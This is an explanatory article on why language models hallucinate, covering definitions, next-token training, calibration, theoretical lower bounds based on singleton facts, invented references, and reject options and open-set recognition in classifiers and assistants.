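# Hallucination in language models as a result of training objectives, missing abstention and conflicting demands

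## What hallucination is and how language models are trained

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on language models. Some of their output is false but reads as fluently and confidently as the rest. Such output is commonly called hallucination.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report that on 11 November 2025 they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong. None of the chatbots searched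 the web, and none abstained. Abstaining means declining to answer, either by saying "I don't know" or by asking for more context. A reliable human assistant would probably have abstained here.

A made-up acronym does little harm. A made-up capacity limit for an elevator, to take another of their examples, could do a great deal.

### What counts as a hallucination

From here on, hallucination means a plausible falsehood that a language model states confidently, as Kalai and colleagues use the word. This excludes gibberish and hedged guesses ("perhaps 1974, but I am not sure"). It also excludes lucky guesses, although the same process may produce both lucky guesses and hallucinations.

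Hallucination is also called "confabulation." NIST, the US standards agency, prefers this term in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which notes the objection that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. NIST's term is somewhat broader, as it also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something the system generated earlier in the same conversation.

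People often confuse hallucination with three other failures. One is contradicting a document the user supplied. Suppose the document says the 2024 Summer Olympics were in Cape Town, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model outputs "Paris". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta, classes this as an "intrinsic" hallucination because it conflicts with the input, even though Paris is in fact correct. Under the definition above, it is a failure of faithfulness to a source rather than a hallucination, and a system can fail this way even when every sentence it outputs is true.

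Falsehoods in the training text are a different matter. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, collected about 150,000 outputs from 14 models, broke them into single checkable facts, and traced some of the false ones back to the text on which models had trained. They sorted these errors by origin:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training text, and the model produced a wrong one anyway.
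- Type B: the wrong fact was itself in the training text, or the model took a fact out of context.
- Type C: neither the correct fact nor the wrong one was there, and the model made something up.

Models have recommended software packages that do not exist, often using names that were already in the training text (Type B). They have also given the wrong university for a US senator, even though the training text often contained the right one (Type A). Repeating a falsehood from the training text technically meets the definition of hallucination used here, because the reader still sees a confident false statement, but the error is easily explained by the text the model learned from. Theories of hallucination mostly try to explain the errors that remain when the training text is accurate.

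Reasoning errors are harder to distinguish from hallucination. A model can have every fact it needs and still draw a wrong conclusion. Ravichander and colleagues ask models whether 7411 is prime (it is) and count "no" as a hallucination. A survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), classifies flawed chains of inference as failures of faithfulness. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper with the PGGB example, uses the question "How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK?". A wrong count is also a confident falsehood, so the distinction is not sharp. It is still useful, because anyone can work out the number of Ds from the question alone, but no one can work out what an unfamiliar acronym means by reasoning alone.

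Researchers sort these cases differently because they disagree about what to check the output against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) trace how this changed in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. In early work on machine translation, a hallucination was a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied the word to any passage that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Once models began answering questions without a source document, the word came to cover false statements about the world. In the paper's example, a model receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and the user asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that answer a hallucination, but a researcher who works on general question answering might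 not.

Bang and colleagues instead define hallucination relative to the model's own training data. In their example, a user in late 2024 asks a model whose training data end in September 2023 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false but agrees with the training data, so they call it a failure of "factuality", not a hallucination. A description of Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop, is a hallucination under their definition and nearly all others. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same distinction.

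This has some merit because it separates a model that is out of date, which fresh documents can help, from one that makes things up, which needs to abstain more. But it is hard to apply, because commercial developers often do not disclose what they trained on. Bang and colleagues, for example, have to assume that Wikipedia is in the training data of most advanced models. Outsiders can more easily check whether an answer is true of the world, which is one reason to prefer the definition adopted here, under which the Tokyo answer counts as a hallucination.

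Liu and colleagues propose that every study state its reference world, how much of that world was available to the model, and which source prevails when two conflict. A headline hallucination rate means little without these details. In the HALoGEN tests, between 4% and 86% of the factual claims GPT-4 (2023) generated were false or unsupported, depending on the task.

### Predicting the next token

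Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Models have trouble counting letters partly because the letters inside a token are not separate items in the input. For most other purposes, tokens can be thought of as words.

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, consists of predicting the next token across a huge body of text. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, put the usual scale at trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, books and code. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these. Write q for the model's probabilities. For three words,

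q(w₁ w₂ w₃) = q(w₁) × q(w₂ | w₁) × q(w₃ | w₁ w₂)

where the bar means "given". Take the sentence "Snow is white", and suppose the model gives "Snow" a probability of 0.01 as an opening word, "is" a probability of 0.2 after "Snow", and "white" a probability of 0.5 after "Snow is". The sentence as a whole then has probability 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001.

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so as to make a quantity called the cross-entropy loss as small as possible. If p is the distribution from which the training text comes, the loss is

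L(q) = E[−log q(x)], with x drawn from p

that is, the average, over real texts x, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to x. Because the logarithm turns a product into a sum, each word contributes its own term. With natural logarithms "Snow is white" contributes 4.61 + 1.61 + 0.69 = 6.91. If the model had given "white" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the last term would have been 0.11 and the total 6.32. Researchers often report the same information as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Here it is 10, meaning that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among ten words at each step.

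Each term in the formula depends only on the probability given to the word that came next, not on whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false. If the corpus contained "Snow is green" a thousand times, the loss would fall as the probability of "green" after "Snow is" rose.

During pretraining, the model always predicts from the real preceding words, even where it would have predicted different ones. In use, the software instead draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for every later token.

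Pretraining produces a base model, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet adapted to any particular task. A base model continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, or with more questions if the opening resembles a page of exam questions.

### From base model to assistant

Developers turn a base model into an assistant in further stages called post-training. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on a much smaller collection of prompts paired with good answers. The loss is the same as before and only the data change. Some answers come from people and some from larger models.

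Sources disagree somewhat about how much a model learns during fine-tuning. *Controllable AI* holds that fine-tuning mainly draws out and formats abilities the model already has, while van Duijn and colleagues also describe it as a way to add specialist knowledge. This matters for hallucination because the example answers used in fine-tuning may state facts that the base model never learned.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. Here the model generates its own answers and receives a score, the reward R, for each. Training then raises the expected reward,

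E[R(x)], with x drawn from q

In the earlier formula, for pretraining, x comes from existing text, p, and training moves the model towards that text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates x itself, and R alone determines what training moves it towards.

Rewards come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's preferences among answers are used to train a second model, which then scores new answers in their place. Van Duijn and colleagues list fewer hallucinations among the aims of this training, along with polite and inoffensive answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for instance by running the code or comparing a sum with the known solution, and returns +1 or −1. One common method samples several answers to the same question and favours those that score better than the others. In both kinds of training,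 whoever designs the reward decides how to score "I don't know".

### Calibration

The standard test of a model's probabilities is calibration, which comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, on about 10% of the days given a 10% chance, and so on. Kalai and colleagues credit this strict version to the statistician A. P. Dawid (1982) and mention a much looser one, which requires only that the average forecast match the overall frequency of rain.

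A forecaster can be calibrated without being skilled. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning passes even the strict test of calibration, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

A language model is calibrated if, for example, the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. Being calibrated is different from being free of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence in each answer, and so has zero calibration error. A model that answers everything correctly with 0% confidence never hallucinates but has the worst possible calibration error.

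### Closed-set and open-set tasks

Some systems cannot decline to answer, however uncertain they are. For example, an image classifier trained only on photographs of cats and dogs outputs two probabilities for each picture, one for "cat" and one for "dog", which must add up to one. Given a picture of a truck, it might return 0.9 for "cat", which would mean only that it scored "cat" much higher than "dog".

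This is a closed-set task, meaning that every input must receive one of the known answers. In an open-set task, some inputs belong to none of the known classes, so the system needs a way to output "none of these" or "unknown". Xu (2025) similarly distinguishes a closed world, where the cases met in use follow the same distribution as those in training, from an open world, where new kinds of case keep appearing. The truck is both an open-set and an open-world problem, because no label exists for it and nothing like it was in the training photographs.

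An obvious fix is to have the system report its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes a simple model that learns a sine wave from points in a limited range and attaches an error band to each prediction. Outside that range its predictions are wrong, but the band widens, which warns the user. Most machine-learning models in practical use lack this ability, according to Valdenegro-Toro, and it is imperfect in those that have it. For example, a network trained on handwritten digits reported very low uncertainty for some pictures of clothing.

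Four explanations of hallucination build on these ideas. The first is that a model pretrained on finite data will make errors about facts the data scarcely cover, even if it predicts text well. The second is that language models have no built-in way to decline, which would put a model with an unfamiliar question in the same position as the classifier with the truck. The third is that most of the tests developers use to compare models give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer. The fourth is that people want several things from a model at once, including accuracy, and no model can provide them all.

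## The view that errors follow from predicting text learned from finite data

On this view, a language model would hallucinate even if all its training text were true, and one can estimate how often by counting the facts that the text states only once. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for models that generate text without a prompt. They later extended the proof to questions and abstentions with Nachum and Zhang, first in a preprint (2025) and then in the *Nature* paper (2026) that opens with the PGGB example.

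### The original argument

The same probabilities that make software good at predicting text can make it generate false statements. For example, in the sentence "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday", a phone keyboard that suggests the next word should offer "sandwich" after "tuna", perhaps with "salad" as an alternative. A good predictor therefore gives many sentences of this form some probability. If the same software generates such sentences, nearly all of them will be false, because Wilkins did not eat most of the lunches they could describe.

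Kalai and Vempala call a claim of this kind a "factoid". It may be true or false, but no rule connects it to other claims. By contrast, a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers, so there is no statistical reason for it to get an inequality such as 17 < 252395 wrong, even if the training text never contains that inequality.

The proof relies on several assumptions, some of which make the model's task easier than it is in practice. It assumes that every training document is true and contains at most one factoid, and that false factoids greatly outnumber true ones. The most important assumption is regularity, which means that, given the training text, all factoids absent from it are equally likely to be true. This assumption fails for someone who eats the same lunch every day, and a model that learned this pattern would hallucinate less about that person's lunches.

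Calibration also has to apply to claims rather than tokens. Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, have well-calibrated word probabilities but rarely produce plausible falsehoods, because their output is mostly gibberish. Kalai and Vempala therefore group claims a model generates with the same probability, and call the model calibrated if the claims in each group have that probability, on average, in real text.

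Under these assumptions, with probability at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ m − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids / false factoids) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents and m is the number of facts that appear in exactly one of them, divided by n. If half of all posts about lunch describe a lunch that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should get about half of its own lunch reports wrong. A much stronger general bound is impossible, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than m. It repeats memorised facts most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen factoid at random, so nobody would want to use it.

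The same bound applies to any method of fitting the distribution of documents, even one that doesn't produce one token at a time. The loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so predicting tokens well and fitting the distribution of whole documents are the same goal.

### Turning a generator into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues prove that generating valid text is at least as hard as judging whether a text is valid, although the two seem like different skills. Their proof is a reduction, which is a proof that one problem is at least as hard as another.

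A finite set of plausible texts consists of valid texts, V, and errors, E, and |V| and |E| are the number of texts in each. As before, p is the distribution from which the training text comes and q is the model's distribution. The training text contains no errors, so all of p's probability is on V. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability of E under q.

Now imagine a test in which half the texts come from p and the other half come from E, with every error equally likely. The task is to say which texts are valid. Kalai and colleagues call this is-it-valid classification, and any language model can do it without further training. The rule is to call a text x valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and to call it an error otherwise. The threshold 1/|E| is the probability that each error would have if the model generated nothing but errors, all equally often. Write mis for the share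 of the test that this classifier gets wrong. Then, for any model at all,

err ≥ 2 × mis − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Let T be the set of texts that the classifier labels as valid. Then δ is the absolute difference between q(T), which is how often the model's output falls in T, and p(T), which is how often real text does.

For example, suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, and all 365 dates are equally likely. One date is valid and 364 are false. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half the test, so mis is 1/2. No date falls in T, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 0.99725. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.99726, so the bound is almost exact.

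To prove the theorem, split the texts at the threshold and compare the model's errors with the classifier's mistakes on each side.

Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are errors that it labels as valid. Errors make up half the test and are all equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/(2|E|) in the test. The model generates each of these mislabeled errors with a probability greater than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high. Above the threshold, the model's error rate is therefore at least double the misclassification rate.

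Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid texts that it labels as errors. The probability that a text from p falls below the threshold is twice the share of the test that these mistakes make up. The model's output falls below the threshold with the same probability, to within δ. At most |V| valid texts are below the threshold, and the model generates each with probability at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. Everything else that the model generates below the threshold is an error. Adding the bounds for errors above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

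The version with prompts has the same form, but |V| is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt and |E| is the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt.

A bound like this must also hold for models that never err. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check it against several such models in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT. One of these models always outputs "I don't know". Suppose that 80% of the training examples about a birthday state the date and 20% say "I don't know", which counts as valid. Only "I don't know" falls in T, so q(T) is 1, p(T) is 0.2 and δ is 0.8. The classifier misses the true date, which makes up 0.4 of the test. The bound is 0.8 − 2/364 − 0.8, which is slightly below zero, so the model's error rate of zero satisfies it.

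A model that only recites its training text also avoids errors by predicting poorly. If that text covers 70% of what its source would produce, then δ is 0.3, which cancels the 0.3 that comes from misclassification. Horokh and Rizzo also consider a model that picks at random from all the valid texts. It has a δ of zero and makes no errors, but its probabilities already separate every valid text from every invalid one. Finite training text does not supply the information needed to do that for arbitrary facts.

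### Why pretraining makes δ small

Kalai and colleagues argue that minimising the cross-entropy loss in pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ stayed large, the theorem would imply little about real models.

Suppose that 70% of real text falls in T but the model gives T a total probability of only 0.6, so that δ is 0.1. Multiply the model's probability for every text in T by some number s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one again. The loss changes by

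log(1 + (s − 1) × q(T)) − p(T) × log s

The slope of this expression at s = 1 is q(T) − p(T), which is −0.1 here, so raising s a little lowers the loss. The loss is lowest when s is about 1.56, where the model gives T a probability of 0.7 and the loss is about 0.02 lower than at s = 1. In general, the size of the slope at s = 1 is δ. Whenever δ is above zero, some small rescaling would reduce the loss, so training has not yet reached a local minimum.

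This only works if the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment, or something close to it. A large neural network probably meets this requirement easily, although the derivation doesn't prove that any particular training run does.

A small δ is a weak condition because it concerns a single threshold, whereas the usual measures of calibration cover the whole range of probabilities. Even a model that had learned nothing and gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero. An auditor could estimate δ by comparing how often training samples and the model's own outputs exceed the threshold, but would first need a value for |E|, which is easy to find for birthdays and hard for ordinary prose.

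The 2025 preprint from OpenAI reprints a plot in which the base version of GPT-4 (2023) is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, which is some evidence that base models are calibrated in a related sense. But choosing between A, B, C and D is a much narrower task than generating claims, so the plot supports the argument only indirectly.

### Facts that appear only once

The reduction links hallucination to misclassification but does not determine how high the misclassification rate will be. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues answer this question with a method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

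The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a birdwatcher lists 100 birds, 12 of which belong to species that appear on the list only once. The estimated probability that the next bird will belong to a new species is 12/100. To see why, suppose we remove one bird from the list at random. Its species is missing from the other 99 entries exactly when it was listed only once, which is true of 12 of the 100 birds. The estimate works whether species are equally common or a few dominate, and it becomes more accurate as the list grows.

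In the arbitrary-facts theorem, questions take the place of species. Each question has a set of possible answers, one of which is chosen at random to be correct. The training data consist of N examples, each a question paired with either the correct answer or "I don't know". A question is a singleton if exactly one example pairs it with the correct answer. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N.

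The denominator of the singleton rate is the number of statements, not the number of people. Suppose the training data state a birthday ten times: Einstein's six times, Marie Curie's twice, and two other people's once each. The singleton rate is 2/10, even though half of the four people are singletons. The rate estimates the chance that the next statement of a birthday will concern someone whose birthday is not yet in the data.

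For such a person, the classifier cannot do better than chance on average. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues point out that a model's probabilities cannot depend on an answer that was never in its training data, so the correct date can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. Suppose the classifier calls 73 of the 365 dates valid. It then rejects the correct date with a probability of 0.8 and accepts, on average, a fifth of the false dates. The correct date and the false dates each count for half of the test, so the expected misclassification rate is (0.8 + 0.2)/2, or 1/2. The result is the same for any number of dates the classifier calls valid.

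The misclassification rate is therefore at least about half the probability of meeting an unseen fact. The factor of 2 in the reduction cancels the half, and the singleton rate estimates the probability of an unseen fact. With probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is again the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The term that contains N allows for bad luck in the sample, and it shrinks slowly:

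| Training examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.005 |

The theorem gives no useful bound with 10,000 examples unless more than 90% of them are singletons, but with a billion examples the correction hardly matters. With that many examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound for birthdays is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.005 − δ, or about 19% for a calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient way to build a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate, with the same numbers, is just under 20%. So for calibrated models with a lot of data, the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate that anyone can guarantee.

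The large correction at 10,000 examples seems to come from the method of proof, so it is no reason to expect models trained on little data to hallucinate less. The equivalent term in Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound, 7/√n, is only 0.07 at that size. Their bound is weaker in another way, because it also subtracts 300 times the ratio of true to false factoids. For birthdays that would be 300/364, or 0.82, regardless of the amount of data, while the later theorem subtracts only 2/364.

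When the formula is applied to one kind of fact, N should be the number of examples of that kind. A corpus may contain many billions of sentences but only a million statements of birthdays. With N at a million and a singleton rate of 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to about 8%.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that singletons are likely to include dates that appear in only one obituary and details from the minutes of town meetings. Models rarely get country capitals wrong. Most capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is near zero and the theorem gives no reason to expect errors about them.

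### Why training on "I don't know" does not remove the bound

The bound in the arbitrary-facts theorem holds even when the training text contains plenty of abstentions, so the rarity of abstentions can't fully explain why base models hallucinate, and adding more would not be a complete fix.

Suppose that texts that bring up an obscure person's birthday say "I don't know" 30% of the time and give the date 70% of the time, but the model's training data never included the date. The calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues construct also outputs "I don't know" 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over 365 dates, so nearly all the dates it gives are wrong.

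Abstaining more often would prevent these errors but raise the loss. With natural logarithms, the expected loss of the model just described is 4.74. A model that gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.99 and shares the remaining 0.01 among the dates has an expected loss of 7.36, because real text states a date 70% of the time and this model gives every date almost no probability. Pretraining would therefore push this model back towards guessing.

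Abstentions in the training text reflect what the writers did not know. An obituary writer usually knows the date of birth and has no reason to write "I don't know". A useful assistant would have to abstain where its own training data are insufficient, and it does not learn to do that by copying how often the writers abstained.

### Errors from poor models

Missing facts are one cause of misclassification. A model can also misclassify because it cannot represent the pattern, or represents it badly, even when the data contain everything it needs. Statisticians call this misspecification. In a standard example, a classifier that can only draw a straight line cannot separate the inside of a circle from the outside.

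The reduction also covers this case. A given family of language models yields one classifier for each choice of parameters and threshold. If opt is the lowest misclassification rate among these classifiers, then every language model in the family has an error rate of at least 2 × opt − |V|/|E| − δ, whatever data it trained on.

For multiple-choice questions with exactly one valid answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a version in which δ disappears. If every question has at least C options,

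err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

One example is a trigram model that has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The model uses only the last two words, "out of", which are the same in both sentences, so it must give "her mind" the same probability each time. If that probability is 0.7, the model is wrong 30% of the time on the first sentence and 70% of the time on the second. Whatever the probability, the average error is 50%, which is also what the formula gives when C is 2 and opt is 1/2. More training text would not lower this error rate. A longer context would, but models that work by counting word sequences need exponentially more data as the sequences get longer.

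Letter counting is a more recent example. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, according to the preprint from OpenAI, while Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave answers as high as 6 and 7. DeepSeek-R1, which generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D. If the two DeepSeek models trained on similar data, as the preprint assumes, missing facts cannot explain the difference. A more likely cause is the split into tokens (here D, EEP, SEE and K), a problem that spelling the word out avoids.

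The preprint also applies the reduction to problems that take too much computation to solve. Suppose the training text pairs encrypted messages with their correct decryptions. A calibrated model that cannot break the cipher will get nearly all new messages wrong, although the information needed to decrypt them may be available in principle. This practical limit is separate from the proofs about what no program can compute, which belong to a different explanation of hallucination.

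Users can also ask questions unlike any in the training text. The theorem that covers prompts assumes that questions in training and in use come from the same distribution, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when they don't.

### Models that give up calibration

Kalai and Vempala reject the view that hallucination is unavoidable, although their paper's title has probably encouraged it. Their bound applies to calibrated models, and a finished assistant need not be calibrated in this sense. The later preprint gives the example of a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, and its miscalibration, δ, is large.

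Post-training can move a model away from calibration because it rewards something other than predicting text. After reinforcement learning, GPT-4 was less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions than its base version and hallucinated less. This fits the theory, although it is a single case from 2023 and post-training also changed many other things. In a talk on the OpenAI preprint, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. The argument from pretraining therefore explains why base models make things up but not why assistants still do so after developers have tried to stop them. Kalai and colleagues explain that separately, by how tests score abstentions.

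Losing calibration does not by itself prevent errors. A model that always gives 7 March as an unknown person's birthday, with complete confidence, is badly miscalibrated and almost always wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study what else a model has to give up to avoid errors. They keep the 2023 paper's framework, including its regularity assumption about which unseen facts are true, and define the innovation rate as the probability that a model generates a statement not in its training data.

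They prove that in this framework, a model with any innovation almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. Only a model that never goes beyond its training data can avoid hallucination entirely. If a model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false because false statements are far more common. If it concentrates on a few, it has no information about which ones to choose and will very likely choose wrongly. If at most one in a million unseen statements is true, then with probability at least 99%, at least 99.99% of the model's innovation is false.

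Das and Srivastava also remove an assumption that Kalai and Vempala needed to rule out the possibility that a large enough corpus would eliminate hallucination. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds has an error term that grows with the size of the training data, so with enough data it guarantees nothing. They filled this gap with a second regularity assumption, that all unseen factoids have the same expected probability of appearing in text. Das and Srivastava's bound for calibrated models doesn't need this assumption, but it is much weaker. It divides the probability of unseen facts by roughly the number of facts that could be true, so with a million possible facts the bound is close to zero. The bound based on the innovation rate is much more informative.

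The researchers tested the link between innovation rate and hallucination rate on about 2,350 short customer reviews. They trained simple models that predict each word from the one to six words before it, and counted a generated text as a hallucination if a judge decided it was not a review. The researchers and four language models served as judges, and for every judge the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about factual claims, since a text can read like a real review and still be false, and the models were tiny by current standards.

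The more important limitation is in the framework, where a statement counts as true only if the source of the training text could have produced it, and unseen truths look just like unseen falsehoods. This describes strangers' birthdays well, but not arithmetic or conclusions that follow from known facts, where a model can say many new and true things. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on a model's output might reduce hallucination without reducing innovation, because it supplies the information about truth that the training text lacks. Without feedback or a source to consult, a model has to recall an arbitrary fact or abstain.

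Facts in real text are also less separate than the proofs require. For example, the statement that Alexa Wilkins had lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday implies that Wilkins has eaten there. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that such overlaps, and documents that contain several facts, might lower the minimum hallucination rate below their bound.

### Invented references

References to books and articles that do not exist are among the best-known hallucinations. In 2023, a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research containing invented court cases. The singleton argument does not easily explain these errors. Authors want people to find their work, so the same reference tends to appear on a personal web page, in a CV, in online indexes and in other papers. If so, few references are singletons, and the theorem gives no reason to expect models to invent them.

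This does not contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many references along with everything else. Kalai and colleagues attribute the problem to poor representation, and note that a neural network is less reliable than a simple database of titles built from the same training text. Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper measures them. Nobody in this line of work has calculated opt for a large language model, so almost any error that the singleton rate does not explain can be attributed to a poor model.

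The claim that references are usually repeated is also untested here, since it rests on reasoning about why people publish rather than on a count of references in a corpus. An obscure paper may appear only once, even if a famous one appears thousands of times. Users may also ask for papers on a topic so narrow that none exist, and such questions fall outside the distribution that the theorem assumes.

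The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the references are in the training text and the model stores them badly, then looking them up in a database built from that text should remove many of the errors, as Kalai and Vempala propose. If most of the missing references are singletons or absent from the training text, the model would need new sources or would have to abstain more often. Experiments that control how often each fact appears in training can separate these causes better than studies of references collected from the web. Kalai and colleagues describe such experiments as largely supporting the singleton prediction.

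## The view that models have no built-in way to decline

On this view, a language model makes things up because it has no built-in way to decline, much as a classifier trained on cats and dogs labels a truck "cat" because it has no "none of these" option. If this is right, adding such an option should help. Researchers have tried this with image classifiers and, more recently, with language models.

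### How a closed set produces confident errors

The last step in most classifiers is a function called softmax, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities. If the score for "cat" is a and the score for "dog" is b, then

p(cat) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

and "dog" gets the rest. Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 5 and 2.8 give "cat" a probability of 0.9, and so do scores of −5 and −7.2. A truck may score far lower on both classes than any real cat or dog does, but softmax discards that information.

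The oldest remedy is the reject option, which lets a classifier return no label. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for trading errors against rejections, which is to reject an input when its highest class probability falls below a threshold. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0.2 for a rejection. If the top class has probability p, the average penalty for using that label is 1 − p, so rejecting has the lower penalty whenever p is below 0.8.

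This works well for a blurred photograph that could be a cat or a dog, but not for the truck, whose 0.9 passes the threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls the first case ambiguity and the second novelty. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) explains that some classifiers draw a boundary between classes and become more confident the further an input lies from it. A very strange input can therefore receive a very confident label.

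Open-set recognition methods are designed to directly detect inputs that belong to none of the known classes. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) replaced softmax with OpenMax, which uses the pattern of scores across all classes. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales, whereas an artificial image built to fool the network may raise only the hammerhead score. OpenMax compares each image's pattern with the average pattern for its highest-scoring classes. If the two are far apart, it moves part of the score to an extra "unknown" class.

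Of the 80,000 test images, 30,000 were fooling images or came from classes absent from training. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than the unmodified network. Settings that rejected more of the unknown images also rejected more of the known ones.

Training on far more data has not removed the problem. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested six classifiers that match a picture to a user-editable list of labels in ordinary words. They ran every picture twice, once with its correct label on the list and once without. When they set the threshold for accepting an answer to keep 95% of the correct answers, about half of the accepted answers were for pictures whose label was missing. Adding more and more labels to the list made performance worse.

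They also tested seven object detectors, most of which already had a "background" class for anything not on the list. Before filtering by confidence, the detectors still averaged about 20 to 300 of these errors per image. An "other" option helps little if the model has not learned when to select it.

### Whether the analogy holds for language models

A language model also ends in a softmax, but its options are tokens. This set is closed, since some token has to follow any prompt, but the model can still decline to answer by producing the few ordinary tokens that spell out "I don't know".

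However, a model can decline more easily at the start of an answer than in the middle of a sentence. "I don't know" is a natural way to begin an answer, but hardly anyone writes "Her birthday is I don't know". Once a model has generated "Her birthday is", a date is by far the most likely continuation. The analogy with the closed set is strongest at this point, because the sentence already presupposes an answer.

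The larger gap is that pretraining does not connect expressions of ignorance to what the model doesn't know. Abstentions in training text reflect the writers' ignorance, and the pretraining loss does not refer to what the model has or has not learned. Adding more abstentions to the text does not remove the statistical bound on errors.

A base model also doesn't reduce its loss by declining when it doesn't recognise a name. Suppose a text begins "The botanist Ilse Marrander was born in". The next word is probably a place, whether Marrander is a real person or a character in a novel. Recognising a famous name helps the model predict the right place, but when the name is unfamiliar, the model should just spread its probability over more places.

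Post-training can give models part of the missing mechanism for declining. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten assistant models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their test questions had no definite answer, and others came with documents that lacked the necessary information. Before a model generated anything, the researchers compared its score for the likeliest token that would begin an abstention with its score for the likeliest other token. In 97.6% of cases, the higher score correctly predicted whether the model would abstain.

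Judging by the difference between the scores, the models leaned further towards answering a randomly chosen answerable question than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time, on average. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions and towards abstaining on 32% of the answerable ones. These models have the option to abstain but often use it on the wrong questions, whereas models that only lacked the option would be expected to abstain too rarely.

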